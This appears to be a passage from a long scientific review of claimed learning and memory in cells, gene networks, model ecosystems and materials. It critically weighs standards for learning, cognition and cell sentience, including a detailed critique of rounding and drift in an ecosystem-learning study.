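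They also built a two-layer circuit whose output should be high when at least two of three inputs are high. The first version gave the wrong output for two of the eight input combinations, but lowering the arabinose dose corrected both.

To test whether an algorithm could find good settings for the circuit, the researchers measured every combination of six arabinose doses, four promoter variants and eight input cases three times, for a total of 576 samples. They then applied a version of backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial neural networks, to the stored results. The algorithm adjusted the weights outside the cells and found a working combination after three rounds.

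The human cells use a winner-take-all design, in which two sets of proteins compete. Each input protein helps join the halves of an enzyme that cuts other proteins. The completed enzyme removes a tag that would otherwise cause the cell to destroy it, and it disables the rival enzyme. This combination of self-support and mutual inhibition resembles the toggle switch, but it acts on existing proteins without turning genes on or off.

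In simulations, the enzyme with the larger input almost completely took over, but in the laboratory the balance shifted more gradually towards the correct enzyme. Chen and colleagues suggest that uneven delivery of the DNA may explain this. Averages over many cells can also hide sudden changes in individual cells, as they did in early studies of *Stentor*. To tell whether each cell makes an all-or-none decision, researchers would need to compare single cells that had received similar amounts of every protein.

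The researchers also connected the circuit to an enzyme that triggers cell death, so that the relative amounts of the inputs determined whether many of the cells lived or died. Such a circuit could be useful in medicine if the inputs were natural signs of disease, but the researchers supplied both inputs themselves.

Unlike the bacteria trained to play tic-tac-toe, none of these circuits changed its own weights in response to experience.

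### Load, crosstalk and drift

Larger circuits burden the cell more because making extra proteins uses energy and materials that the cell needs for growth. *Engineered microbial consortia* (Duncker, Holmes and You, 2021) describes dividing the work among populations as a way to reduce this burden.

But one strain can outgrow another. If two strains start in equal numbers, and one divides every 30 minutes while the other divides every 33, the first will be about 3.5 times as common after ten hours of unrestricted growth. Its input will then count 3.5 times as much as it should, even though no promoter has changed. Li and colleagues limited this problem by growing the senders separately and mixing them with the receivers for only 90 minutes. Rizik and colleagues reported stable outputs for about ten hours in several of their circuits, which is long enough for an experiment but much too short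 for many practical uses.

Crosstalk occurs when a signal affects a part of the circuit it should not. In the consortium, input chemical left over from activated senders could switch on senders that were supposed to stay off. Blocking this response required another set of genes, which increased the load. The protein circuit needs a different cutting enzyme for each output, and these enzymes must not cut one another's targets. Chen and colleagues say the supply of reliable enzymes currently limits the size of their network.

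Noise also limits the number of inputs. If 25 inputs are on and each varies independently by 10%, their total has a standard deviation of half an input. A difference of one input is then only two standard deviations, so the cells would often make mistakes when patterns differed by a single square.

Natural communities face similar constraints, but nobody has designed their signals to represent numbers. *Synthetic Microbial Community Biosensors*, a 2026 review, notes that many such communities divide sensing, signalling and chemical processing among their members, which it says resembles distributed sensing but does not make them biosensors in the strict engineering sense.

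### Reading the recent past from a fixed network

A network can also use information about earlier inputs without changing its links. Ripples in a pond carry information about when and where a stone landed until they fade, and reservoir computing uses a network with feedback in much the same way. The network, called the reservoir, stays fixed. Training changes only a readout, which combines the current states of the reservoir's parts into an output.

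Suppose a pulse raises the levels of two proteins, A and B, by 1. From one time step to the next, half of A remains but only a quarter of B. Two different readouts of the same proteins then give these results:

| When the pulse came | A | B | 4A − 4B | 2B − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One step ago | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Two steps ago | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.75 | −0.13 |
| Three steps ago | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.44 | −0.09 |

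The readout 4A − 4B responds to a recent pulse but not to one that has just arrived, while 2B − A responds mainly to a pulse arriving now. Changing the readout changes what the system computes without changing how A and B behave. With more proteins that respond in different ways, a readout can distinguish events further back in time.

Vidal-Saez and Garcia-Ojalvo (2025), in *Structural determinants of soft memory in recurrent biological networks*, investigated whether the gene network of *E. coli* could serve as a reservoir. They use "soft memory" for the ability to store recent information without rewiring. A database lists 3,236 nodes in this network, but only 70 belong to the core in which genes feed back on one another. The researchers simulated that core with these equations:

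x_t = tanh(W_in·u_t + W·x_{t−1})

y_t = W_out·x_t

Here u_t is the input at time t, x_t is the list of the genes' states, and y_t is the output. W contains the strengths of the links within the core, and tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps each state between −1 and 1. The researchers took the links from the database, including whether each one activates or represses, but they drew the link strengths at random and trained only W_out.

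To measure memory, they fed random numbers into the network and trained the readout to reproduce the number from k steps earlier. They recorded the largest k at which the squared correlation between the output and the correct number was above 0.5.

Memory depended on the overall strength of the links. Traces of earlier inputs disappeared quickly when the links were weak, but links that were too strong made the network chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in its state grew over time. Memory lasted longest near the boundary between these two behaviours. There is no direct evidence that real gene networks operate near this boundary, but the model makes a testable prediction. If gene expression starts at the level that gives the longest memory, either raising or lowering it across the whole cell should shorten the memory.

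Performance also depended on the balance between activation and repression. It was best when about 40–60% of the links were repressive, and in the real core 41% are. Vidal-Saez and Garcia-Ojalvo suggest that evolution may have tuned this balance for memory. But the favourable range is broad and the real network is near its lower end, so the match is only weak evidence of tuning.

The researchers also looked for small patterns of links that support memory. The core has 55 genes that regulate themselves and 28 pairs that regulate each other, compared with about 5 and about 10 expected in a random network of the same size. When they removed genes to make 2,394 smaller networks, those with more of these feedback loops generally retained information for longer, and mutual regulation seemed especially effective. Feedforward loops, in which one gene affects another both directly and through a third,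 were not necessary.

The smaller networks differed in size as well as structure, and larger ones generally had longer memory. The researchers adjusted the number of loops for network size, but comparing networks with the same number of genes would separate the effects of size and structure more clearly. They also found two networks of about 40 genes that performed nearly as well as the full core, which could make experiments easier.

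One task resembled the way *E. coli* prepares for a loss of oxygen when the temperature rises. The output had to be high only when one signal arrived six steps after another. The simulated core could do this, but only after the researchers trained the readout using ridge regression, a statistical method that compares many outputs with the correct answers. They acknowledge that this isn't a realistic way to train a biological network, and suggest that evolution could do the training instead.

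The equations also leave out random fluctuations. A computer can recover a trace that has shrunk to a thousandth of its original size, but in a cell with a few hundred copies of a protein, noise would hide it. The model gives the memory's duration in steps, not minutes, so it is unclear how long it would last in a real bacterium.

Researchers could test the idea by giving living *E. coli* many sequences of two chemicals and measuring the activity of several core genes. They could train a computer readout on the gene activity from some sequences and see whether it identified past signals in the rest. Success would show that the cells carry usable information about the recent past. To show that the cells themselves use it, researchers would also need to find a natural gene whose response depends on the order or timing of the two chemicals, and show that disrupting the core's feedback removes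 that dependence.

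## Is learning being defined too widely?

A fixed gene network can keep traces of its last few inputs, and a toggle switch can keep a trace of one indefinitely. Whether either has learned depends on the definition of learning. *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)* reports that Barron and colleagues collected 58 definitions. Claims about learning in systems without neurons mostly rely on one of three standards, which differ in strictness.

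### Three standards

The widest definition of learning is any change in a system's responses that results from past input. Barron and colleagues proposed something close to this as an umbrella for all 58 definitions. Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research* describes a slightly narrower version from the psychologists Jan De Houwer and Sean Hughes. They count any change in behaviour that adapts to regular features of the environment, whether in a school of fish, a robot or a set of genes. A wide definition makes researchers in different fields more likely to notice that they are working on similar problems, and nobody has to decide in advance that only brains can learn, but the widest version also includes changes such as a crease in a sheet of paper.

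A middle standard requires a profile of hallmarks, like the ten for habituation. *Learning in Plants* describes a profile for sensitization too: stronger stimuli are more likely to cause it, it spreads to similar stimuli, and repeating the sensitizing stimulus tends to weaken its effect. Researchers can test for hallmarks without knowing the mechanism, which is useful because habituation probably has no single mechanism even among animals, as *Habituation as optimal filtering* points out. But the result depends on how many hallmarks a researcher requires, and a simple electronic circuit can show the two necessary ones, decline and recovery.

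The strictest standard requires a specific association, shown against controls, that is useful to the organism and stored in a form it can keep or revise. Research on animals gives a good reason to be this demanding. Gunawardena describes Leon Kamin's experiment on blocking, in which an animal first learns that one signal predicts a shock. When a second signal is then added, so that both come before the shock, the animal fails to learn about the second one, which always accompanies the shock but adds no information. If a cell showed blocking, it would be hard to argue that it was merely sensitized.

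But this standard excludes habituation, which psychologists have long counted as learning and Abramson and Levin treat as a building block for more complex kinds. Usefulness is also hard to establish in a laboratory, where the signals are often artificial.

Gunawardena's definition, based on gains in information, doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. He also requires the system to represent the information internally in a usable form, to exclude systems that respond only passively to their environment. Although this requirement sounds strict, his definition is still broad enough to include bacterial chemotaxis and the gene switches that guide a cell's development.

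### Training an ecosystem

The hardest case for the wide standard is *Training Ecosystems*, in which Adrita Samanta, Hananel Hazan and Michael Levin (2026) looked for learning in a standard model of two species:

dx/dt = r_x·x·(1 − (x + α_xy·y)/K_x)

dy/dt = r_y·y·(1 − (y + α_yx·x)/K_y)

Here x and y are the sizes of the two populations, and r_x and r_y are their growth rates. The coefficient α_xy measures how strongly y holds back x, and α_yx measures the reverse. The populations start at 25 and 5, and the researchers chose K_x and K_y so that these numbers balance.

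The variables x and y are called prey and predator, but the equations describe two competitors, such as two grasses in the same field. Each species slows the other's growth, whereas predators should do better when there are more prey.

The researchers added between 5 and 25 prey at regular intervals and measured how long x took to return to within 5% of its level before the pulse. They then fitted a straight line to the recovery times. If recovery took longer with each pulse, by more than 0.01 time units on average, they called it sensitization. If it got shorter by more than 0.01, they called it habituation. Of about 220,000 sets of parameters, 30.0% sensitized, 3.2% habituated and the rest were stable. (The ranges they list would give 423,360 sets, so it is unclear how they arrived at the smaller number.)

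They also reported "number learning" in 3.1% of the sets. In these, the recovery time varied by no more than 1.5% for at least two pulses, jumped by more than 3% from one pulse to the next, and then stayed steady again for at least two. The jump could come anywhere from the 2nd pulse to the 18th. The researchers interpret it as a primitive kind of counting. The jump disappeared when they added random noise of 0.5% of the starting population, while habituation and sensitization survived noise of 5%, in one example of each.

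### Drift and rounding

Much of this behaviour depends on the product of the two competition coefficients. If y falls by 1, x can grow by α_xy, which lowers the level that y can sustain by α_xy·α_yx. The disturbance shrinks if this product is below 1, but if it is above 1, the disturbance grows until one species drives out the other, much as one gene shuts off the other in a toggle switch. Of the 36 pairs of coefficients tested, the product is above 1 in 21, exactly 1 in one, and below 1 in 14.

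When the product is just below 1, the populations do return to balance, but slowly. For small disturbances, the slower part of the return happens at this rate:

λ = ½·[(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4ab(1 − α_xy·α_yx))]

where a = 25·r_x/K_x and b = 5·r_y/K_y. The table applies this to the examples that the researchers chose to illustrate each category.

| Category | α_xy·α_yx | Time between pulses | Slow disturbance left at the next pulse |
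|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | 0.72 | 35 | 36% |
| Stable | 0.88 | 50 | 49% |
| Sensitization | 0.96 | 60 | 81% |
| Number learning | 1.04 | 55 | 118% |

In all four examples, the next pulse arrives before the ecosystem has recovered from the last one, so it isn't surprising that recovery times can change. This doesn't rule out habituation, since the leaky-integrator models also use a slowly fading trace. But when the product is above 1, the disturbance keeps growing without any more pulses, so repetition may contribute little to the change.

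A simple control would separate the two by giving one copy of the model all the pulses and another only the first and last. If the final recovery time changed equally in both, the cause would be drift. The researchers did not sort their counts by the product of the coefficients, so the published figures don't show how much of the 30% this would remove.

The thresholds are also very low. Over ten pulses, a slope of 0.01 adds up to 0.1 time units, which is one step of the simulation. The researchers call this a 10% change when recovery takes 10 time units, but it is 1%. But the average sensitizing case had a slope of 0.12, so the low threshold can't explain the whole category.

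Number learning may be largely a rounding effect. The simulation records recovery times only in steps of 0.1. Suppose the true time starts at 2.955 and rises by 0.01 with each pulse. The simulation would round it up to 3.0 for the first five pulses and to 3.1 from the sixth. The ecosystem would seem to have counted to six, because the recorded time jumps by 3.3% at the sixth pulse and is flat on either side. If the true time started at 2.925 instead, the ecosystem would seem to have counted to nine.

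Rounding would also explain why noise removed the jumps easily, and why tiny changes in pulse size moved the jump irregularly between the 2nd and 11th pulses. This explanation works only if recovery takes less than about 3.3 time units, because otherwise one time step is less than 3% of the recovery time. Many recoveries are probably that short. With a = 0.83, for example, 10 extra prey shrink to within 5% of the baseline in about 2.5 time units. Running the simulation again with steps of 0.01 would show whether rounding caused the jumps.

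Another of their experiments casts doubt on whether the ecosystem counts pulses. With pulses of one size, the jump came at the 3rd pulse, and with a smaller size it came at the 10th. The researchers then ran the larger pulses first and switched to the smaller ones at the 7th pulse. The jump came at the 10th pulse again, and they concluded that the earlier count made no difference. But the 10th pulse was only about the fourth small one. If the ecosystem had started counting again at the switch, the jump should have come around the 16th. The timing of the jump may depend on how much time has passed, which would make sense because the product in this example is 1.10.

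### Is learning everywhere?

Samanta, Hazan and Levin expect learning to be nearly everywhere. Equations similar to those in their model describe chemical reactions and epidemics, and they regard the possibility that such systems also learn as "a feature, not a bug". They chose their thresholds by looking at preliminary runs, and defend this by pointing out that Pavlov could not have found conditioning if he had set the threshold for salivation at a litre. They also argue that the result could have been negative, because the model might have been too rigid or too chaotic to show any trend. They accept that number learning looks like a system crossing from one attractor's basin into another's, but think that describing it as learning suggests experiments that physicists and ecologists have neglected.

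The last argument is good, and giving a model repeated pulses is a reasonable experiment, but the names the researchers give to the results are a problem. In animals, weaker stimuli usually cause more habituation. But when the researchers varied pulse strength in one example, habituation appeared only when the pulse was at least about 80% of the population. They also describe no test of whether the original recovery time returns after a rest, although it probably would in their habituating example, because the disturbance fades fairly quickly.

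The label also depends on what they measure. They repeated the analysis using the change in x's baseline level across each pulse instead of the recovery time. Of the 35,140 parameter sets that showed a trend on both measures, 90.6% were sensitizing by recovery time and habituating by change in baseline level. Different responses in one animal can also change in opposite directions, but the model provides no basis for deciding which measure is the ecosystem's response.

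The alternative reading, that the definition no longer separates learners from other systems, seems more convincing in this case. If we know that a dog has learned to expect food after a bell, we can predict other things, such as what will happen if the bell keeps ringing without food. We can predict much less from knowing that this ecosystem has "sensitized" than from knowing the product of its two coefficients.

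Real ecosystems give little support to the idea that learning is common, either. The researchers tested parameters from three published models, two of which describe the same lynx and hares, and all three were stable. The researchers suggest that such systems are close to the learning region, but the published coefficients are between 0.01 and 0.2, while the lowest value in the main search was 0.8. The largest product of the published coefficients is 0.01, far below 1.

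### Materials that adapt

Researchers have made similar claims about nonliving materials. Zuo, Panda and colleagues (2017), in *Habituation based synaptic plasticity and organismic learning in a quantum perovskite*, used the phrase "organismic learning" for a crystal. *Electromagnetic Radiation Stimulated Learning in Perovskite Nickelates* describes exposing a thin film to ten cycles of ultraviolet light, each with ten minutes on and ten minutes off. The light changed the film's electrical resistance less with each cycle, which the researchers call habituation.

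One useful hallmark is recovery without intervention. Smart and colleagues point out that nickelates exposed to ultraviolet light do not return to their original state by themselves within the time of an experiment. A related material, nickel oxide, responds less and less to pulses of hydrogen and needs a pulse of ozone to restore its response. But when a different experiment used electrical pulses on nickel oxide, its resistance returned to baseline once the pulses stopped, so the same material can pass or fail this test depending on the stimulus.

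Networks of tiny silver wires come closer to the strict standard. In *Self-Organising Memristive Networks as Physical Learning Systems*, Caravelli, Milano and colleagues (2025) explain that a voltage pushes silver ions across the junctions between wires, forming conducting filaments that dissolve within milliseconds to seconds after the voltage stops. A stronger voltage can break a wire, and new filaments can then form across the gap, permanently changing the network's layout. The network therefore has short-term and long-term memory, and Caravelli and colleagues say that such networks have demonstrated associative learning. If one also passed an unpaired control, the only part of the strict standard it would clearly fail is usefulness to the organism, since the network is not an organism.

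In *Learning without neurons in physical systems*, Stern and Murugan (2022) distinguish learning from memory in a way that also applies to nonliving systems. They separate the parts of a material that respond to a stimulus from the parts that determine how it responds, and say that learning changes the second group according to a rule. In one simulation, a creased sheet folded in response to patterns of forces. The creases that bent most became softer if the sheet folded correctly and stiffer if it didn't, and the sheet gradually learned to sort the patterns into two classes. They conclude that learning needs selective memory that the right stimulus can retrieve in a useful form.

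The model ecosystem has no such rule. Its populations change, but its coefficients never do. This dividing line is imperfect, because a variable that changes slowly enough can act as an adjustable setting for the faster ones, as the weight proteins do in designs for Pavlovian bacteria. Not all physicists want such a line. *Learning by training* (2025) uses "learning" for a memory that emerges in packings of spheres after researchers retune them in cycles, while acknowledging that the system "was never asked to learn" and has no goal or reward.

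### Applying the standards

| System | Any lasting change | Hallmarks | Specific association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene that keeps itself on | Yes | No, because it does not recover when the signal stops | No, because there is only one signal |
| Conditioned models of gene networks | Yes | Not shown, because nobody tested recovery | Not shown without an unpaired control |
| *Stentor* | Yes | Yes, for habituation to taps | Not shown without an unpaired control |
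| Model ecosystem | Yes | Not shown, and pulse strength has the opposite effect | No, because there is only one stimulus |
| Nickelate film under ultraviolet light | Yes | No, because it does not recover by itself | No, because there is only one stimulus |

Every system in the table meets the widest standard, so it can't be used to distinguish them. "Memory" is already a good word for what they have in common. The hallmarks do distinguish them, in ways that matter to biologists, such as showing whether a cell has stopped responding because it is filtering out a harmless tap or because it is worn out.

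The strict standard is right for claims of Pavlovian conditioning, but it would be a poor definition of learning in general. It would exclude both *Stentor* getting used to taps and a person getting used to trains outside the window.

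## Do these findings show cognition or sentience?

A *Stentor* that stops contracting when researchers tap it repeatedly has learned, by most definitions. Some researchers say that such a cell also has cognition, a general word for abilities such as perceiving, remembering and deciding. A few say that it has feelings too. Each claim needs its own evidence, because someone can accept that a cell has cognition and still deny that it feels anything.

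### Does cognition need a brain?

Researchers who study basal cognition look for the origins of mental abilities in organisms without brains. *Reframing cognition* (2021), the introduction to a collection of papers on the subject, argues that studying how simple organisms get to know and use their surroundings should help explain how humans do similar things.

Pamela Lyon, a leading advocate of this approach, compares cognition with respiration. Biologists began by wondering about human breath and ended up with a chemical process that humans share with bacteria. They don't judge respiration in other species by how closely it resembles ours, and Lyon thinks they should treat cognition the same way. Lyon (2015), in *The cognitive cell*, defines it as the mechanisms an organism has for becoming familiar with its environment, valuing it and interacting with it in order to survive, thrive and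 reproduce. She contrasts a broad, biological sense of each mental ability with a narrow, human one:

| Ability | Broad sense | Narrow sense |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Keeping information for any length of time | Keeping information that is no longer tied to an immediate stimulus |
| Learning | Behaviour changes with experience | Pavlovian conditioning, or changing the rules that govern behaviour |
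| Anticipation | Acting as though one event will follow another | Expecting something because of past experience, and planning for it |
| Awareness | Turning towards something or attending to it | There is something it is like to be the organism |

*E. coli* has memory in the broad sense, because the methyl groups on its receptors keep a trace of the last few seconds. Lyon accepts that scientists can't settle whether to call bacteria cognitive until they agree on what cognition is. Using the broad senses does no harm as long as nobody switches senses in the middle of an argument. A bacterium that swims towards food may be "aware" in the broad sense given in the last row of the table, but it doesn't follow that being one feels like anything.

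A definition can also be too broad to be useful. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela held that living is itself a process of cognition. In *Principles of Minimal Cognition*, van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken (2006) object that we would then need another word for what a rabbit has and a carrot lacks. They propose that cognition begins with sensorimotor coordination, in which an organism senses its surroundings and moves in response.

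Other philosophers had argued that this takes a nervous system, because behaviour has to run faster than metabolism and partly independently of it. But the chemotaxis system of *E. coli* does a similar job, carrying signals within milliseconds from the receptors to the flagella, the filaments that propel the cell. So van Duijn and colleagues count swimming towards food as cognition. They don't count switching on the genes for using lactose, because that changes only the cell's metabolism, not where the cell is.

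On this account, learning is neither necessary nor sufficient for cognition. A toggle switch that keeps a record of exposure to a chemical for 22 hours isn't cognitive, while chemotaxis is, even though the cell's memory lasts only seconds or minutes. If so, most of the evidence about gene networks has no bearing on cognition, however good it is as evidence of memory. But it isn't obvious why movement should matter so much, since a cell that makes an enzyme and uses up the lactose around it has also changed its surroundings. Keijzer has since proposed a broader subject for the cognitive sciences, which he calls cobolism and which includes all the structures, processes and outside events that an organism uses to keep its metabolism going.

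### Levin's test

In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Michael Levin (2022) describes intelligence as competence at navigating any kind of space, not only the physical space that organisms move through. He includes the space of possible gene expression patterns, so a cell that changes its gene expression to survive a new stress would also be navigating.

He also proposes a practical test for how much mind to ascribe to a system, which is to choose whatever description lets us predict and control it most efficiently. To change what a clock does, we have to alter its parts, but with a thermostat we can just change the set temperature. A dog responds to rewards, and a person may respond to an argument. *Mind Everywhere*, a 2026 paper that develops this idea, notes that there is little point in using language on something that can't understand it.

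Levin's best example is a pigeon that has to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. No one could produce the right pecks by controlling its neurons one by one, but a trainer can do it by rewarding the pigeon with food. The trainer succeeds without knowing how the pigeon's brain works, because treating the pigeon as a learner is the right approach.

The test is useful partly because a system can fail it. Levin points out that a thermos doesn't "know" whether to keep a drink hot or cold, because thermodynamics predicts its behaviour at least as well as any theory of what it knows. He suggests that gene networks might pass, and cites simulations in which they seem to learn. But in a simulation, researchers already have equations that predict everything the network will do. Calling the network a learner would be useful if it made the effect of a new drug schedule easier to predict,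 but nobody has shown this in a living cell.

Levin argues that there can be no sharp line between systems with and without cognition. If there were one, a parent without cognition must at some point have had offspring with it. Engineers can also now build hybrids with any proportion of living cells and machinery. This is a good argument against a sharp line, but it doesn't show that everything has a little cognition, just as the lack of an exact moment when a child becomes an adult doesn't make a newborn slightly adult.

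### Must a cell's states be about something?

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa set a much higher standard for cognition. Lee, in *What is cognitive about plant cognition*, summarises it as roughly computation over representations with non-derived content. A representation is a state that stands for something else. Its content is derived if it has its meaning only because people gave it that meaning, as when they agreed that a red traffic light means "stop". A driver's thought that the light is red has non-derived content, because its meaning doesn't depend on any such agreement.

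The bacteria trained to play tic-tac-toe don't meet this standard, because the ratio of plasmids in a culture represents the value of a move only because the experimenters chose that meaning. Unmodified *E. coli* is harder to judge, since nobody assigned a meaning to the methyl groups on its receptors.

Adams would say that the methyl groups merely carry information, as smoke does about fire. *A Continuum of Intentionality*, by Sims, sets out and criticises a 2018 paper in which Adams holds that cognition requires states with the kind of content that concepts have, which can be true or false. For example, someone can think that a room is getting warmer without thinking that its air molecules are gaining energy, although these are the same event. Adams regards the responses of bacteria and plants as hardwired reactions to what they sense.

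A bacterium's states might be capable of error. Suppose a chemist adds a substance that fits a food receptor but has no food value, and the cell swims towards it. If the receptor evolved because it led cells to food, we can call this an error without anyone having given the receptor a meaning. The bacterium would then have a simple kind of non-derived content, though nothing like a concept. Whether this counts as content depends on how physical states get their content, and philosophers don't agree on how they do.

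Sims accepts that cognition has to be about something but denies that it requires concepts, because cognitive scientists study many abilities that don't seem to need them. For example, a baseball fielder can catch a high ball by running so that the ball stays steady in his view, without working out where it will land. Sims suggests ranking organisms by how far ahead their internal states let them prepare. By that measure, a *Physarum* that slows down when the next cold spell is due would rank above a bacterium following a gradient, if the *Physarum* result holds up.

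Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, in *Are plants cognitive?*, defend plant cognition against Adams by arguing that plant behaviour is in many ways like animal behaviour. The experiments on peas are too weak as evidence of Pavlovian learning to support their case. Colaço (2022) argues in *Why studying plant cognition is valuable, even if plants aren’t cognitive* that the research can be worthwhile whether or not plants are cognitive. More experiments probably won't end the dispute about bacteria, since both sides accept most of the same facts about how *E. coli* swims.

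### Morgan's canon

People who doubt that simple organisms have minds often appeal to the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan's rule that researchers shouldn't explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one is enough. *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists* quotes his 1903 version, which adds that the rule doesn't exclude the higher explanation if there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher process. People often forget this qualification.

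Over 70% of the animal cognition researchers surveyed in *The hidden side of animal cognition research* agreed that the rule was important when interpreting experiments, though some warned against applying it blindly. *Not Null Enough* objects to the related habit of accepting the simplest hypothesis until someone disproves it. A null hypothesis in statistics gets special treatment for mathematical and experimental reasons that don't apply when researchers choose between two psychological explanations.

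Levin replies that ascribing too little mind to a system is also risky. We may miss useful therapies if gene networks can learn and nobody tries to train them, and we may mistreat some beings. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* goes further, arguing that overestimating a system's agency is no worse than underestimating it.

That can't be true in general, because the consequences depend on the case. Trying an unlikely training schedule on cells in a dish may waste a few weeks. But a patient could die if a doctor replaces an effective drug with a harmless one, assuming that the patient's cells have learned to respond to the substitute.

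The canon is a rule about which explanation to prefer, so it matters most when the evidence can't decide between two. Good experiments can often settle the question without it. Researchers used harder taps to rule out fatigue as the explanation for habituation in *Stentor*, and absorbed sodium turned out to explain *Physarum*'s habituation to salt quite well.

### Are all cells sentient?

The psychologist Arthur Reber and the plant biologist František Baluška believe that every living cell has feelings. *The CBC theory and its entailments* (Reber, Miller and colleagues, 2023) describes their theory, the Cellular Basis of Consciousness, which holds that all living things, and only living things, are conscious and self-aware, with experiences that feel good or bad.

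Their main argument is that bacteria show associative learning, stable memory, navigation and decision-making, and that "dumb" genetic mechanisms could not conceivably produce all of these. Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024), in *Cell consciousness*, reply that there is no convincing evidence of associative learning in bacteria. They say natural selection explains how *E. coli* anticipates a loss of oxygen.

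Even if bacteria could learn associations, it would take a further argument to show that they feel anything. Reber and colleagues obscure this by treating "cognition", "sentience" and "consciousness" as loose synonyms. *Debunking a myth*, a critique of claims about plant consciousness, says they also assume that a cell's actions must be either robotic or conscious. A cell's chemistry can be flexible enough to produce complex behaviour that is neither.

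Some of the rebuttals are weaker than others. Robinson and colleagues argue that consciousness has no place in a bacterium's navigation because a fairly simple set of equations can describe it. But equations might one day describe a human brain too, and that wouldn't show that people feel nothing. They also write that all the standard theories limit consciousness to organisms with neurons and a sufficiently complex brain. Yet they summarize one of these theories, integrated information theory, as implying that even simple nonliving systems have some consciousness.

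Reber and colleagues also pose what they call the emergentist's dilemma. Anyone who thinks that birds, for example, were the first sentient animals must explain how they evolved from ancestors that felt nothing. *Neurobiological emergentism*, a 2025 paper, answers that sensing and feeling emerged at different stages, with single cells able to sense their surroundings without a nervous system and sentience arising much later. The dilemma also applies to Reber and colleagues, because placing the origin of feeling at the origin of life moves the problem without solving it. They admit that they have to explain how chemistry gave rise to the first sentient cell. As *How to Live in the Moment* argues, evolutionary reasoning alone can't adequately test a theory of what consciousness does, and experiments on humans and other animals are needed.

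Reber and colleagues also argue that plants respond to anaesthetics and make some of them, and ask why a plant would do so if it felt no pain. Robinson and colleagues explain that anaesthetics act on parts of cells, such as ion channels, that plants and animals both have. An effect on a plant's channels is therefore not evidence that the plant feels pain. The compounds that plants make are mostly defences against animals and infections, and a plant cell releases them only when it ruptures, which is too late to relieve that cell.

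Levin is more tentative about consciousness than about cognition. He suggests that consciousness comes in degrees and that nothing in the universe may lack it entirely, but he doubts that an outside observer can establish anything definite about it. If he is right, experiments on habituation or conditioning could not show that a cell feels anything unless researchers first had a reason to link that kind of behaviour with feeling.

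### Open-ended learning as a marker

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have tried to supply that reason by proposing that one demanding kind of learning, which they call unlimited associative learning, marks the evolutionary transition to consciousness. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* (Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2016) gives an earlier version of the proposal. *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020) explains the reasoning through a comparison with life.

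Biologists disagree about what life is, but most would accept that anything with a boundary, a metabolism, stored information, growth, reproduction and a few other features is alive. An organism seems to need all of these before it can pass on an open-ended variety of forms, as organisms with DNA do, so open-ended heredity is a sign that the transition to life is complete.

For consciousness, Birch and colleagues list eight features that they think most researchers would accept as jointly sufficient in a living organism. These include sharing information between the senses, memory and evaluation, paying attention selectively, and distinguishing oneself from the rest of the world. They argue that unlimited associative learning requires all eight. It has five requirements of its own, and the conditioning experiments on *Paramecium*, amoebae and *Stentor* come nowhere near meeting them all:

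| Requirement | Example in an animal | Evidence in single cells |
|---|---|---|
| Compound stimuli | Learning about a particular combination of colour, sound and smell | The experiments used single signals |
| Novel stimuli | Learning about a signal that had no effect before | Partial: *Paramecium* at first responded little to vibration, but the electric field already steered the amoebae |
| Second-order conditioning | Learning that a bell means food, then that a light means the bell | Not tested |
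| Trace conditioning | Learning about a signal that ends before the food or shock arrives | Unsettled: the vibration overlapped with the shock; *Stentor* got a weak tap one second before a strong one, but an unpaired control is missing |
| Quick changes of value | Losing interest in a signal once the food it predicts has become unpleasant | Not tested |

Simulated cells don't fill these gaps either. The model by Sorek and colleagues learns whole patterns of active receptors. But it adds up each receptor's contribution, so it couldn't learn to respond to either of two stimuli alone but not to both together.

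Birch and colleagues think that most vertebrates, some arthropods (including honey bees and fruit flies), and octopuses, squid and cuttlefish probably have unlimited associative learning. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's 2019 book, says they take a generous view of how widespread consciousness is. Even so, they tentatively leave out sea slugs and nematode worms, which have neurons and can form simple associations. By this standard, even a flawless demonstration of Pavlovian conditioning in *Paramecium* would show only that it can form simple associations, as sea slugs do.

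An organism that fails to meet the standard may still be conscious, because the five requirements are meant to be sufficient, not necessary. Birch and colleagues invite anyone who believes that cells are conscious to propose a simpler marker and show that it, too, requires capacities sufficient for consciousness. They also exclude artificial systems if their open-ended learning exists only because conscious beings designed them. The same reasoning would presumably exclude bacteria that meet the requirements because an engineer added the genes.

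Some philosophers would deny that the eight features are enough for consciousness, because they think it also requires a system to represent its own mental states. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, have since extended the proposal. They suggest that once animals could choose between things they consciously perceived and valued, those choices became a new force in evolution.

### Learning without awareness

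Humans are the best test case because they can say what they experienced. Researchers can flash an image and follow it so quickly with another that people report never having seen the first. Some people with brain damage have blindsight, which means they respond to things in part of their visual field without consciously seeing them. Birch and colleagues expect people to be able to form simple associations, but not open-ended ones, with stimuli they don't consciously see.

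They predict that trace conditioning requires awareness, but that delay conditioning, in which the signal overlaps with what it predicts, may not. The 1979 experiment on *Paramecium* used delay conditioning, so even a successful replication would show a kind of learning that people may be capable of without noticing the signal.

The people in these studies may have been briefly aware of the stimulus and then forgotten it, or been too unsure to report it. Better questioning can make this less likely but can't rule it out.

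Levin's view suggests a more radical reply. He describes a person as a patchwork of many consciousnesses, only one of which can usually talk, so some part of the brain might have experienced the image even though the person sincerely denies seeing it. Robinson and colleagues also cite the objection that unconscious processes such as reflexes would be impossible if every nerve cell were conscious, and Reber and colleagues could answer it in the same way. The reply is coherent, but anyone who relies on it gives up sincere denials, the best evidence we have about when experience is absent. Without that evidence, it is hard to see what finding could count against sentience in a cell.

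The proposal about open-ended learning is easier to test. If people with blindsight could do trace conditioning with new, complex images that they couldn't consciously see, that would be strong evidence against the proposal. If they couldn't, that would support it, but the result would be weaker evidence about bees because it would come from human brains.

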